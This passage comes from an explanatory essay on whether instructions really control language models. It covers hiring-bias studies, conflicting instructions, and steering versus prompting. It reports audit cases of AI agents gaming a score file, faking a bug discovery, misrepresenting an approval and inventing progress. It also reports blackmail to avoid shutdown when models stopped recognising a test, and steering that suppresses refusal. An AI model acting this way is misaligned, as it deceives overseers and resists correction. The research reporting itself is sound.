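A fourth way is to run the same layers several times before each token, a technique called recurrent depth. If the 60-layer model could run its layers three times, it would have the depth of 180 layers and could reach 27 without writing any steps. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a technique of this kind and that it makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The evidence for this is thin. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who analysed the claim, traces it to a report by The Information and warns that the journalist may have meant something else. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention recurrent depth.

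Raschka also points out that repeated layers do not suppress written reasoning. They add computation before each token, as a larger model does, so the model may need to write fewer intermediate steps. If Astra works this way, shorter reasoning texts could explain part of its high score for controlling them.

If a model performed reasoning steps without writing them, a system prompt would still reach the computation, since attention can access it in every forward pass. A logit bias or a forced format could no longer influence those steps. For example, banning "Okay" as the first word of the reasoning would have no effect on them.

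## Instructions that are registered but not followed

When a model doesn't follow an instruction, its output rarely shows why. Suppose an employer tells a model to disregard applicants' race, and two equally qualified applicants of different races still get different results. The model may not have registered the instruction, in which case its hidden states contain no trace of it by the time it decides. It may have registered the instruction but been influenced more by something else, such as a learned bias. Or it may have misread the instruction, for example by taking "do not discriminate" as a request to favour groups that employers have often rejected.

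All of these could produce the same gap between applicants, but the hidden states should differ, and so should the remedy.

| Failure | What researchers should find in the hidden states | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered | No trace of the instruction where the model decides | Repeating the instruction near the decision |
| Outweighed | The instruction, and a stronger competing influence | Weakening the competing influence |
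| Misread | A different request from the one the author meant | Rewording the instruction |

Models probably don't often miss a short prompt entirely, since Usama and Chang could identify a prompt's category at every layer, even for safety prompts. But a model could register that it should be fair without connecting that instruction to the name on a résumé.

A simple formula shows how a leaning can outweigh an instruction. Let *m* be how far an applicant's merits exceed the model's threshold, and let *r* be +1 for applicants from one group and −1 for the other. If *g* is the strength of the leaning and *i* is how strongly the instruction counteracts it, the model recommends an interview when

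*m* + (*g* − *i*)*r* > 0

With *g* = 1 and *i* = 0.6, an applicant's group decides the outcome only if *m* is between −0.4 and 0.4. If nearly all applicants are well above the threshold, the two groups will have almost equal interview rates, even though the instruction has removed only part of the leaning.

### Hiring with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took real résumés of IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest different races and sexes, and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph statement of principles.

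With simple prompts, Black and White applicants did about equally well. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows the gaps in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means that Black applicants had the higher rate.

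| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and edited hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

With Meta's details, the gap was 8.9 points in Claude Sonnet 4, 8.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6 in GPT-4o. Gaps between the sexes were generally smaller and favoured women, the opposite of the bias that the employer in the earlier example feared.

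The threshold could explain part of the increase. Mistral recommended 87% of applicants with simple prompts and 40% with Meta's details, which put more applicants near the borderline. But if merits follow a normal curve, this shift would raise a gap of 2.0 points to only about 3.7. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell less, from about 75% to 59%, yet its gap rose from 1.2 points to 6.6. The details therefore probably strengthened the leaning or weakened the instruction's effect. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because every prompt contained an instruction and the gap depends only on the difference *g* − *i*.

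The models might also have misread the instruction as a request to help disadvantaged groups, which one of the four wordings explicitly forbids. Mistral's gap was 4.1 points with that wording and 14.4 with the brief reminder, which fits a misreading. But the gap was 13.0 with the longest wording, which also warns against favouring either group. In the three closed models, the average gap was larger with the explicit wording (8.3 points) than with the reminder (6.3), so misreading is unlikely to be the main explanation in those models. Karvonen and Marks also suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description contributed to the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it.

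### Editing the record of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks then changed the hidden states of the four open models. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they found a direction *u* that distinguished texts about Black and White people, and the midpoint *b* between the two groups' averages along it. At every token and in every layer, they replaced the hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*

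If the groups average 4 and 2 along *u*, then *b* is 3, and every edited state extends exactly 3 along *u*. They did the same for gender. The edit gives all applicants the same *r* in the earlier formula, so a leaning that works through this direction can no longer affect them differently.

The last column of the table shows how well this worked for race. There are some exceptions to the averages, though. For example, when Gemma-3 12B was instructed to check for hidden assumptions, its gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points after the edit.

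The edit also helped when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which removing names from the applications would not hide. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory applicants by 2.2 and 1.0 points respectively.

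The models had therefore encoded applicants' race and used it despite the instruction. This doesn't show whether they had registered the instruction, because the edit should close the gap either way. To find out, researchers would have to look for the instruction in the hidden states at the point of decision and test whether strengthening it there reduces the gap.

The edit had side effects. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. With Meta's details, it also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rates from about 48% for White applicants and 59% for Black applicants to 67% for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but correcting bias would probably not raise both rates on its own.

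Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision almost closed the racial gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash but left a gap of 3.9 points in GPT-4o. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants widened Gemini's gap to 7.4 points. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning on 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and found no mention of either. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", and the stated reasons were her long experience and transferable skills. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and one stated reason was a lack of experience at a modern technology company.

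### Later hiring tests

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10. Without any instruction about gender, résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher than the same résumés with male names. An instruction to completely disregard name and gender reduced this gap by an estimated 0.023 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. The instruction therefore offset perhaps a seventh of the gap, and at most about two fifths. They tested only one wording of the instruction.

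They also replaced the names with a placeholder, which removed almost the whole gap. The gap had to disappear, because the paired prompts differed only in the name and were identical without it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the bias works, although they regard it as the clearest so far. Removing information is still useful in practice, because an employer who can delete it doesn't need the model to ignore it. But it can also cause problems, and GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

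Leanings also change from one generation of models to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models without any anti-bias instruction. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender. But these prompts did not describe a company's culture, and such details were partly responsible for the large gaps found in 2025, so GPT-5.4-mini might not stay neutral under the 2025 conditions.

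### Rejecting stereotypes and reproducing them

Models can also pass tests of open prejudice and still reproduce stereotypes in less obvious ways. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first asked GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotyped answer but didn't give enough information to support one. GPT-4 correctly answered that there wasn't enough information 98% of the time.

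They then gave eight models lists of words and told them to write one of two group labels after each word. If *A* is the set of words that stereotypes connect with group *a*, *B* is the set for group *b*, and *N* counts how often the model pairs a label with words from a set, the score is

bias = *N*(*a*, *A*) / [*N*(*a*, *A*) + *N*(*a*, *B*)] + *N*(*b*, *B*) / [*N*(*b*, *A*) + *N*(*b*, *B*)] − 1

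A score of 0 means no association and a score of 1 means complete association. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five sciences and two humanities, and "girl" after five humanities and two sciences. That answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

In a related test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It recommended the White candidate as the executive more often. Karvonen and Marks found the reverse, using newer models and a different task. A model may favour a group when it judges applicants one at a time but disfavour the same group when it matches people to jobs, so an employer who corrects one bias can't assume the other is gone.

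The word test prompt did not tell the models to avoid stereotypes, so a biased answer did not disobey it. The task could reasonably be read as a request for common associations. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes asking its title question as a general way to reduce bias in models' answers, and uses one of Bai and colleagues' prompts as an example. ChatGPT completed the word test and, when asked this question, immediately pointed out the bias in its own answer. It could evidently recognise the bias, but the original prompt had not led it to check. But the follow-up question invites self-criticism, so a fair comparison would also put it to models that had given unbiased answers.

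### Conflicting instructions

A model can also fail to follow an instruction because it follows a conflicting one instead. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 a writing task with two incompatible requirements, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. One requirement was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Under the rules OpenAI published for its models in 2024, the developer's instruction should take precedence over the user's.

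When the prompt contained only one requirement, the models met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system prompt and the user message set conflicting requirements, the models followed the system prompt 10% (Qwen 2.5 7B) to 46% (GPT-4o-mini) of the time on average. GPT-4o followed it 41% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30%. Inability to meet the requirements can't explain such a large drop.

The models rarely mentioned the conflict. Llama-3.1-70B mentioned it most often, in 20% of its answers. It had clearly registered both requirements in those answers, yet it followed the system prompt in only 31% of them. It may also have registered both in the answers that didn't mention the conflict.

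Much of the failure seems to come from misreading which instruction takes priority. When Geng and colleagues labelled the requirements and stated which one took priority, Llama-3.1-70B followed the right one 76% of the time, up from 14%. The statement worked about as well in the user's message as in the system prompt. Without these changes, the model apparently did not treat placement in the system prompt as a sign of priority, and a later request could be a correction, as when a user asks for fewer than five sentences after an earlier request for ten.

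Learned preferences probably explain some of the remaining failures. To measure them, Geng and colleagues put both requirements in the user's message without stating a priority, and calculated

preference = (*R*₁ − *R*₂) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are how often the model followed each requirement. Many scores were above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that the model followed one requirement more than three times as often as the other. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more than ten sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out given keywords to including them. On length in words they differed sharply. Qwen strongly favoured answers under 50 words, while Llama-3.1-8B favoured answers over 300.

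These percentages may not hold for current models, although *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still uses the same test. The test doesn't show which influence prevailed inside the model, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of how researchers can find out. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts with a deceptive purpose, such as telling a medical consultant to promote traditional remedies over evidence-based medicine. They scored the answers from 0 (refusing and telling the user about the purpose) to 1 (carrying it out).

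The researchers then trained the model to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its average test score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, where lower is better, although the test never asked it to reflect. After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honest" were more active in the J-lens, and removing this new content largely undid the improvement. In this case, the researchers could identify the content that had outweighed the instruction, and most people would want it to outweigh the instruction.

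### Recognising a test

Whether a model follows a rule can also depend on how it interprets the situation. Gurnee and colleagues examined this in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

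Removing the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark" from the middle layers reduced the share of runs with reasoning that described the situation as a test from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from 0 of 180. If the runs were independent, 0 of 180 would be unlikely with a true rate above about 1.7%, so the increase is probably real.

In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. The main comparison was with the unaltered model, and some of the removed words, such as "experiment", also have other uses. Removing the same number of unrelated vectors would show whether the effect was specific to recognising a test.

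The norm against blackmail presumably came from training rather than the prompt, but whether a model follows an instruction could also depend on whether it believes it is being tested. A model that obeys a system prompt partly because it suspects a test may disobey the same prompt in ordinary use.

Other models don't always show this pattern. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test recognition did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models steered this way. A deployer also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that what models' hidden states encode about being tested only partly matches what the models write about it, and that the match varies between models and layers.

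### Agents that act against their instructions

Failures are harder to diagnose when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. Gurnee and colleagues describe several cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in early 2026.

In one case, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that recorded the score. We can't tell why from its behaviour alone. It may not have registered that the user wanted a real improvement, it may have registered this but given more weight to reaching the target, or it may have taken "improve the score" literally. The J-lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The word "manipulation" counts against an innocent literal reading, because a model that had interpreted the request as an instruction to edit the file would be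 unlikely to represent the edit that way.

In another case, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its approach, and "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception. In a third case, the model had a second agent approve its action, then used the approval as if a person had given it. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" while the model wrote the message.

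These readouts suggest that the model had registered what was wrong with its actions, so something else probably outweighed that information. To confirm this, researchers would have to change those concepts in the model and see whether it acted differently, as they did in the blackmail scenario.

A model can also register something and still appear to have missed it. In an earlier audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply and reported invented progress instead. But the lens had shown "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, so it had identified them as false.

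### Success in ordinary use

For simple requests about the output, it is largely true that prompts usually work and that researchers have gone looking for the exceptions. The 2024 models that handled conflicts badly still met most single requirements. Newer models probably do better on requirements that simple, but the rate depends heavily on the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, followed only 62% of CoT-Control's more unusual instructions about its final answers.

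But a model's success with visible requirements is weak evidence that it follows instructions about how to decide. Anyone can see whether an answer has fewer than five sentences. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, changing the race that a name suggested changed GPT-3.5's decision in only 5.8% of pairs, even without an anti-bias instruction. An employer who added such an instruction and compared a handful of pairs would probably find no difference and might conclude that the instruction had worked.

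## Experiments that could settle how much instructions control

The employer could learn whether the instruction worked by comparing more pairs of applicants, but not how the model reached its decisions. To find that out, researchers have to read or change the model's hidden states. Each method for doing so supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to.

### What each method can establish

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models and for making the models write about those concepts. Linear probes detected the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940, but adding the probes' directions to the hidden states gave an average steering score of only 0.098 out of 2. The difference between the average hidden states with and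 without a concept detected it about as well (0.942) and steered more than twice as well (0.239). Detection scores are therefore a poor guide to which direction affects what the model writes, possibly because a probe can detect something that merely accompanies the concept.

A lens suggests what a hidden state is about, but the J-lens relies on averages over many texts, so it can misread a direction that the model uses unusually in one text. Researchers can check a lens on models whose hidden aims they already know. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. A full check would also need to show that these words do not appear in similar models without those aims.

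If patching or removing a state changes the model's answer, that can show that the answer depended on that state. But the intervention may also create a combination of states that never occurs in normal use, and the answer may change because the model is malfunctioning. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model doesn't use the state, because it may have gotten the same information from elsewhere. Claude probably did this when it continued a passage in Spanish after researchers had replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question.

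Steering shows what adding a vector can do, but not that the model normally uses that direction. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a vector that works on some inputs may have no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. The vector also depends on how researchers make it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors made from the same datasets with different types of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.86 down to 0.07, which is almost a right angle. Many of them still worked well on the same datasets as each other and badly on the same others, so it is risky to call any one of them "the" direction for a concept.

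### Why no prompt matches a steered state exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, a steered hidden state matches no state that a prompt can produce. They argue that if removing a refusal direction makes a model answer harmful requests, it doesn't follow that some prompt could have the same effect.

Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so one could list them all. Each prompt produces one hidden state at a given layer and position, so the states that prompts can reach could also be listed, as separate points in a continuous space. If we shift one of these points by a random vector, the probability of landing exactly on another is zero, just as adding a random real number to 3 almost never gives a whole number.

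Real steering vectors aren't random, because researchers compute them from the model's own hidden states. The proof for such vectors has four steps.

1. Take a steered prompt and any other prompt. Let *h* be the steered run's state just before the vector *v* is added, and *h*′ the state the other prompt produces. All three depend on the model's weights *θ*. Define

   *g*(*θ*) = ‖*h*′(*θ*) − *h*(*θ*) − *v*(*θ*)‖²

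   which is zero only if the two states match exactly.
2. For common types of transformer, *g* is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights has no chance of hitting.
3. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which *g* is above zero, so it isn't zero everywhere. A match therefore has probability zero when the weights are random.
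4. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. Earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) implies that a finite amount of ordinary training doesn't change this.

Someone could still choose a vector to make two states match, but the proof shows that the states would almost surely differ again at the next token.

### How much the theorem rules out

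The theorem builds on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state. "Do not mention spiders" and "Never mention spiders" therefore almost certainly produce different hidden states, although they may have the same effect on every answer. If replacing a prompt requires an exact match, one prompt can't replace another either, so the lack of an exact match doesn't distinguish steering from prompting.

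The theorem also leaves open whether some prompt comes very close. A random real number is almost never whole, but it is always within 0.5 of a whole number. Something similar might hold for prompts, but counting them doesn't tell us whether they are packed closely enough. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ prompts of length ten, but they could still be far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also doesn't account for rounding in real computers, though they saw the same pattern in a heavily rounded version of one model.

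Their experiments used three small models and steering vectors for suppressing refusal and inducing an "evil" persona. They first tried to recover a prompt from its hidden states, one token at a time. This worked for normal states, but steered states matched no token, even at the first position. The nearest match was usually the original token. However, the search covered only prompts of the same length as the original, so it excluded prompts with text added at the beginning, which is how a system prompt would shift those states.

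They then put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B often complied, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two methods work by different means. They may be right, but the distance they used counts every difference between two states, including those caused only by the added examples. The states could still have moved along the refusal direction as the steered ones did, and measuring that movement separately would help to show whether the two methods differ.

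The same behaviour can also arise without a match. When Mishra and colleagues forced the answers to harmful requests to open with "Here", Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 40% to 98%, compared with 100% under steering. A version of Llama 3 trained to withstand changes to its hidden states never complied after the forced opening, but complied 91% of the time under steering. Mishra and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is a crude measure, but the differences are large. Researchers therefore can't tell from success with steering whether text could achieve the same result, and have to test the text separately.

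### How closely steering can imitate a prompt

Steering can exactly reproduce a prompt's effect within one attention head under certain conditions. Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that changing one existing token can have the same effect on a head's output as adding a prompt token. Suppose the last token of a request has attention weight 3 and value (4, 0), and an added prompt token would have weight 1 and value (0, 8). Together they contribute 3 × (4, 0) + 1 × (0, 8) = (12, 8). A single token with weight 4 and value (3, 2) contributes the same amount. Steering can produce such a token only if some direction changes how much attention the token receives without changing its value.

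The match may fail at another position, where the query is different. If the two tokens had weights of 1 and 3 there, the single token would need the value (1, 6), but its value is still (3, 2). Zhu and Zhu show that the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from a set of queries where the match is exact. Longer prompts generally make the match harder to maintain. Zhu and Zhu hold the other states in the layer fixed and don't claim that a whole model could be matched this way.

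*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) looked for an approximate match across a whole model. At every token of the same answer, the researchers subtracted the hidden state without a steering prompt from the hidden state with one. The prompt changed the hidden states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector at every token. They therefore trained a method that uses one direction per layer and adjusts its strength at each token based on that token's hidden state.

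If Δ is the change that the prompt causes and Δ′ the change that steering causes, their measure of error is

‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖

The error is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 for no steering. In a test with prompts that asked Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the trained method had a lower error from layer 10 onwards than other prompts asking for the same trait, so the steered states were closer to the original prompt's states than a rewording's were. This makes the exact mismatch look unimportant here. However, Heyman and Vandeputte trained the vectors to imitate a prompt, so the result doesn't show that every steering vector has a similar prompt. The vector that suppresses refusal might have no close equivalent in text.

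The imitation also failed for several kinds of format instruction, which apparently change the hidden states in ways that one direction per layer can't capture. Gemma-2-9B followed 72% of format instructions with the best steering method and 86% with written instructions. Adding steering to the written instructions raised the figure to 93%.

### Steering against prompting

Because steering acts directly on hidden states, one might expect it to control a model better than text does. In *AxBench*, it usually did worse. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (*C*), how relevant it was to the request (*I*) and how fluent it was (*F*). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

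3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

which is 0 if any of the ratings is 0. Fluent text about the wrong subject therefore scores no better than nonsense about the right one.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Best steering method | 0.543 |
| Difference between average states | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to help select and label the directions, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of retraining that takes relatively little compute. But LoRA scored only 0.615 in the original comparison, well below prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte's method did beat prompting, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one, but the smaller model's answers also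 became noticeably less relevant to the request.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two models. It also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. No method that steers hidden states made the models express the concepts better than prompting did without causing more side effects overall. The higher *AxBench* scores are consistent with this result, because *AxBench* leaves out most of these side effects.

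Steering fewer tokens may be better. Zhu and Zhu steered only a few tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, and then let the model continue normally. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less damage to general abilities. The method also worked for controlling the format of an answer that came after long reasoning. An early change to the hidden states can therefore influence text written much later, as a system prompt does.

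These comparisons are evidence against the idea that text controls a model only weakly because it acts from outside. They don't show that prompts control the model's reasoning, because the scores depend only on the finished text. Two of the comparisons also rely on small models from 2024.

### Instructions as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe prompting and steering as two ways of changing the same thing. They treat a model as if it had a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes how probable the concept was before the evidence. The two effects add up:

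log odds of the concept = *am* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

*m* is the strength of steering, *N* is the number of examples, and *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* are constants fitted to the model's answers. In an invented example with *a* = 2, *b* = −4, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the log odds without steering are −4 + √*N*, so the concept reaches even odds at 16 examples. With steering of strength 1, the log odds are −2 + √*N*, and the concept reaches even odds at 4 examples.

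Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples of how someone with a trait such as narcissism would answer yes/no questions. They fitted the formula using some steering strengths and predicted the model's probabilities at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. But the pattern did not hold under very strong steering, some models barely responded to steering, and the vectors typically worked in only one or a few layers. The prompts consisted of examples, and the formula has no term for the strength of an instruction such as "Do not mention spiders".

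Mishra and colleagues object that prompting and steering are not equivalent inside the model. Both accounts could be right, because the formula predicts the probabilities of answers and the theorem concerns hidden states. A prompt can shift a probability by the same amount as another prompt or a steering vector, but through different hidden states. The formula's accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that an instruction changed the reasoning it was meant to change.

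### Counterfactual reflection training

In a more convincing experiment, researchers would predict a change inside the model, produce it, observe the behaviour, and then undo the change. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a technique they call counterfactual reflection training. They had argued that a model reasons with representations of things it might say later. If so, changing what a model would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption.

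The prediction held in the tests where Claude Haiku 4.5 received deceptive system prompts. Training the model to state ethical principles when interrupted made it behave better even when it wasn't interrupted. Removing the new J-lens content, such as "honest", largely undid the improvement.

Removing the new representations tests whether they affect the behaviour, since the training could have changed both independently. The average score for carrying out the deception fell from 0.38 to 0.05. If removing the new representations had raised it to 0.30 (an invented number), they would account for (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.38 − 0.05), or about 76%, of the drop. The experiment also needs a comparison that removes equally many unrelated representations, because damage to the model could also raise the score.

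This experiment changed the weights, so it doesn't directly test the effect of prompts. But researchers could write the same principles into a system prompt, check whether the same words appear in the J-lens, and remove the representations of those words. If the prompt then stopped affecting behaviour, that would be good evidence that it works through those representations.

### An experiment for the spider case

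"Do not mention spiders" concerns only the words a model uses, so a test of it also needs a second instruction that asks the model to change how it works out its answer. Each prompt below should have at least ten wordings of similar length, and the test should also include runs with no system prompt.

| Prompt | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Word ban | "Do not mention spiders." | Tests control over the output |
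| Concept ban | "Do not use the idea of a spider to find the answer." | Tests control over the process |
| Mere mention | "Some people keep spiders." | Shows the effect of naming the animal |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention lighthouses." | Shows the effect of any prohibition |

Each prompt would come before three kinds of question:

- **"Which animal spins webs?"** invites the forbidden word.
- **"How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?"** normally needs the concept but not the word.
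- **"How many legs does a horse have?"** needs neither, so a change in the answer would be a sign of general damage.

Testing only spiders would not be enough, so the researchers should build similar questions for about 50 other concepts, use half of them to choose the layers, and keep the rest for the final test. They would need open models, such as the Qwen model that Nanda used to replicate the main J-lens results.

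**Where the word ban takes effect.** For the question that invites the word, let *D* be the logit of "spider" minus the logit of "arachnid" just before the answer. It is a graded measure, so it can register an effect too small to change the text. The researchers run the model with the mere mention, then replace the hidden states at every position after the system prompt, at one layer, with those from the word-ban run. The mediated share, which has the same form as the patching measure in *Test, then Route*, is the part of the ban's effect that these states carry:

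*M* = (*D*patched − *D*mention) / (*D*ban − *D*mention)

As an invented example, suppose *D* is 4 with the mention and −4 with the ban in a 40-layer model. If patching after layer 20 lowers *D* from 4 to 2, then *M* = (2 − 4) / (−4 − 4) = 0.25. If patching after layer 30 lowers it to −2, *M* is 0.75. *M* must be 1 after the last layer because the logits depend only on the final state, so the important result is how early *M* rises.

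The researchers should also patch in the other direction, from the mention into the ban. If *D* rises only from −4 to −3, the patch has undone just an eighth of the ban's effect. This could happen even if *M* is large, because later layers can read the ban again from the system prompt. The states at that layer would then be enough to produce much of the avoidance, but not necessary for it.

Two control patches would help researchers avoid misreading the results. Patching in states from another wording of the same ban should leave a word-ban run almost unchanged, and patching in states from the unrelated ban would show how much any prohibition contributes to the effect. Researchers should also discard runs in which a patch makes both "spider" and "arachnid" very unlikely, since the patch has probably garbled the output.

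**Whether the model still uses the concept.** For the question about legs, the researchers replace the middle-layer states at the answering position with those from a matching question about ants. They do this at layers where the animal is already present but the number of legs is not. Let *U* be how much this raises the logit of "6" relative to that of "8". A large *U* means the model relies on which animal is represented there. The share of this use that an instruction removes is

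*K* = 1 − *U*instruction / *U*mention

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *U* is 10 with the mere mention, 9 with the word ban and 2 with the concept ban. Then *K* is 0.1 for the word ban and 0.8 for the concept ban. The 0.8 would show control over the process only for questions the model still answers correctly. On the others, the model might have avoided the concept by failing to work out the answer. Replacing whole states is safer here than swapping J-lens vectors, because a ban might make the model store the animal along a different direction.

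The same design would work in the employer's case. The researchers would replace the states that record an applicant's sex and measure how much the ranking changes, with and without the instruction to disregard the applicant's sex.

| Measurement | If control is superficial | If control is deep | If control is selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* halfway up the layers | Near 0 for every instruction | Well above 0 for every instruction | High for some kinds, such as personas, and low for others, such as word bans |
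| *K* for the word ban | Near 0 | Near 0, because the ban concerns only words | Near 0 |
| *K* for the concept ban | Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 only for kinds of question named in advance |
| Effect of an applicant's recorded sex on the ranking | The same with and without the instruction | Near 0 with the instruction | Removed in some hiring tasks but not others |

To test the selective answer, researchers would have to name those kinds of question in advance. One candidate comes from the finding that prompts can select among methods a model already has but rarely create new ones. The concept ban should then work mainly on questions the model can still answer after researchers remove the animal from its hidden states, because the model must have another way to reach the answer. Researchers could identify those questions without using any ban.

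The two measures could also give different results. If *M* were high halfway up the layers but *K* stayed near 0 for the concept ban, instructions would affect the computation there without producing the requested change. An employer who wants a fair ranking should care more about *K*.
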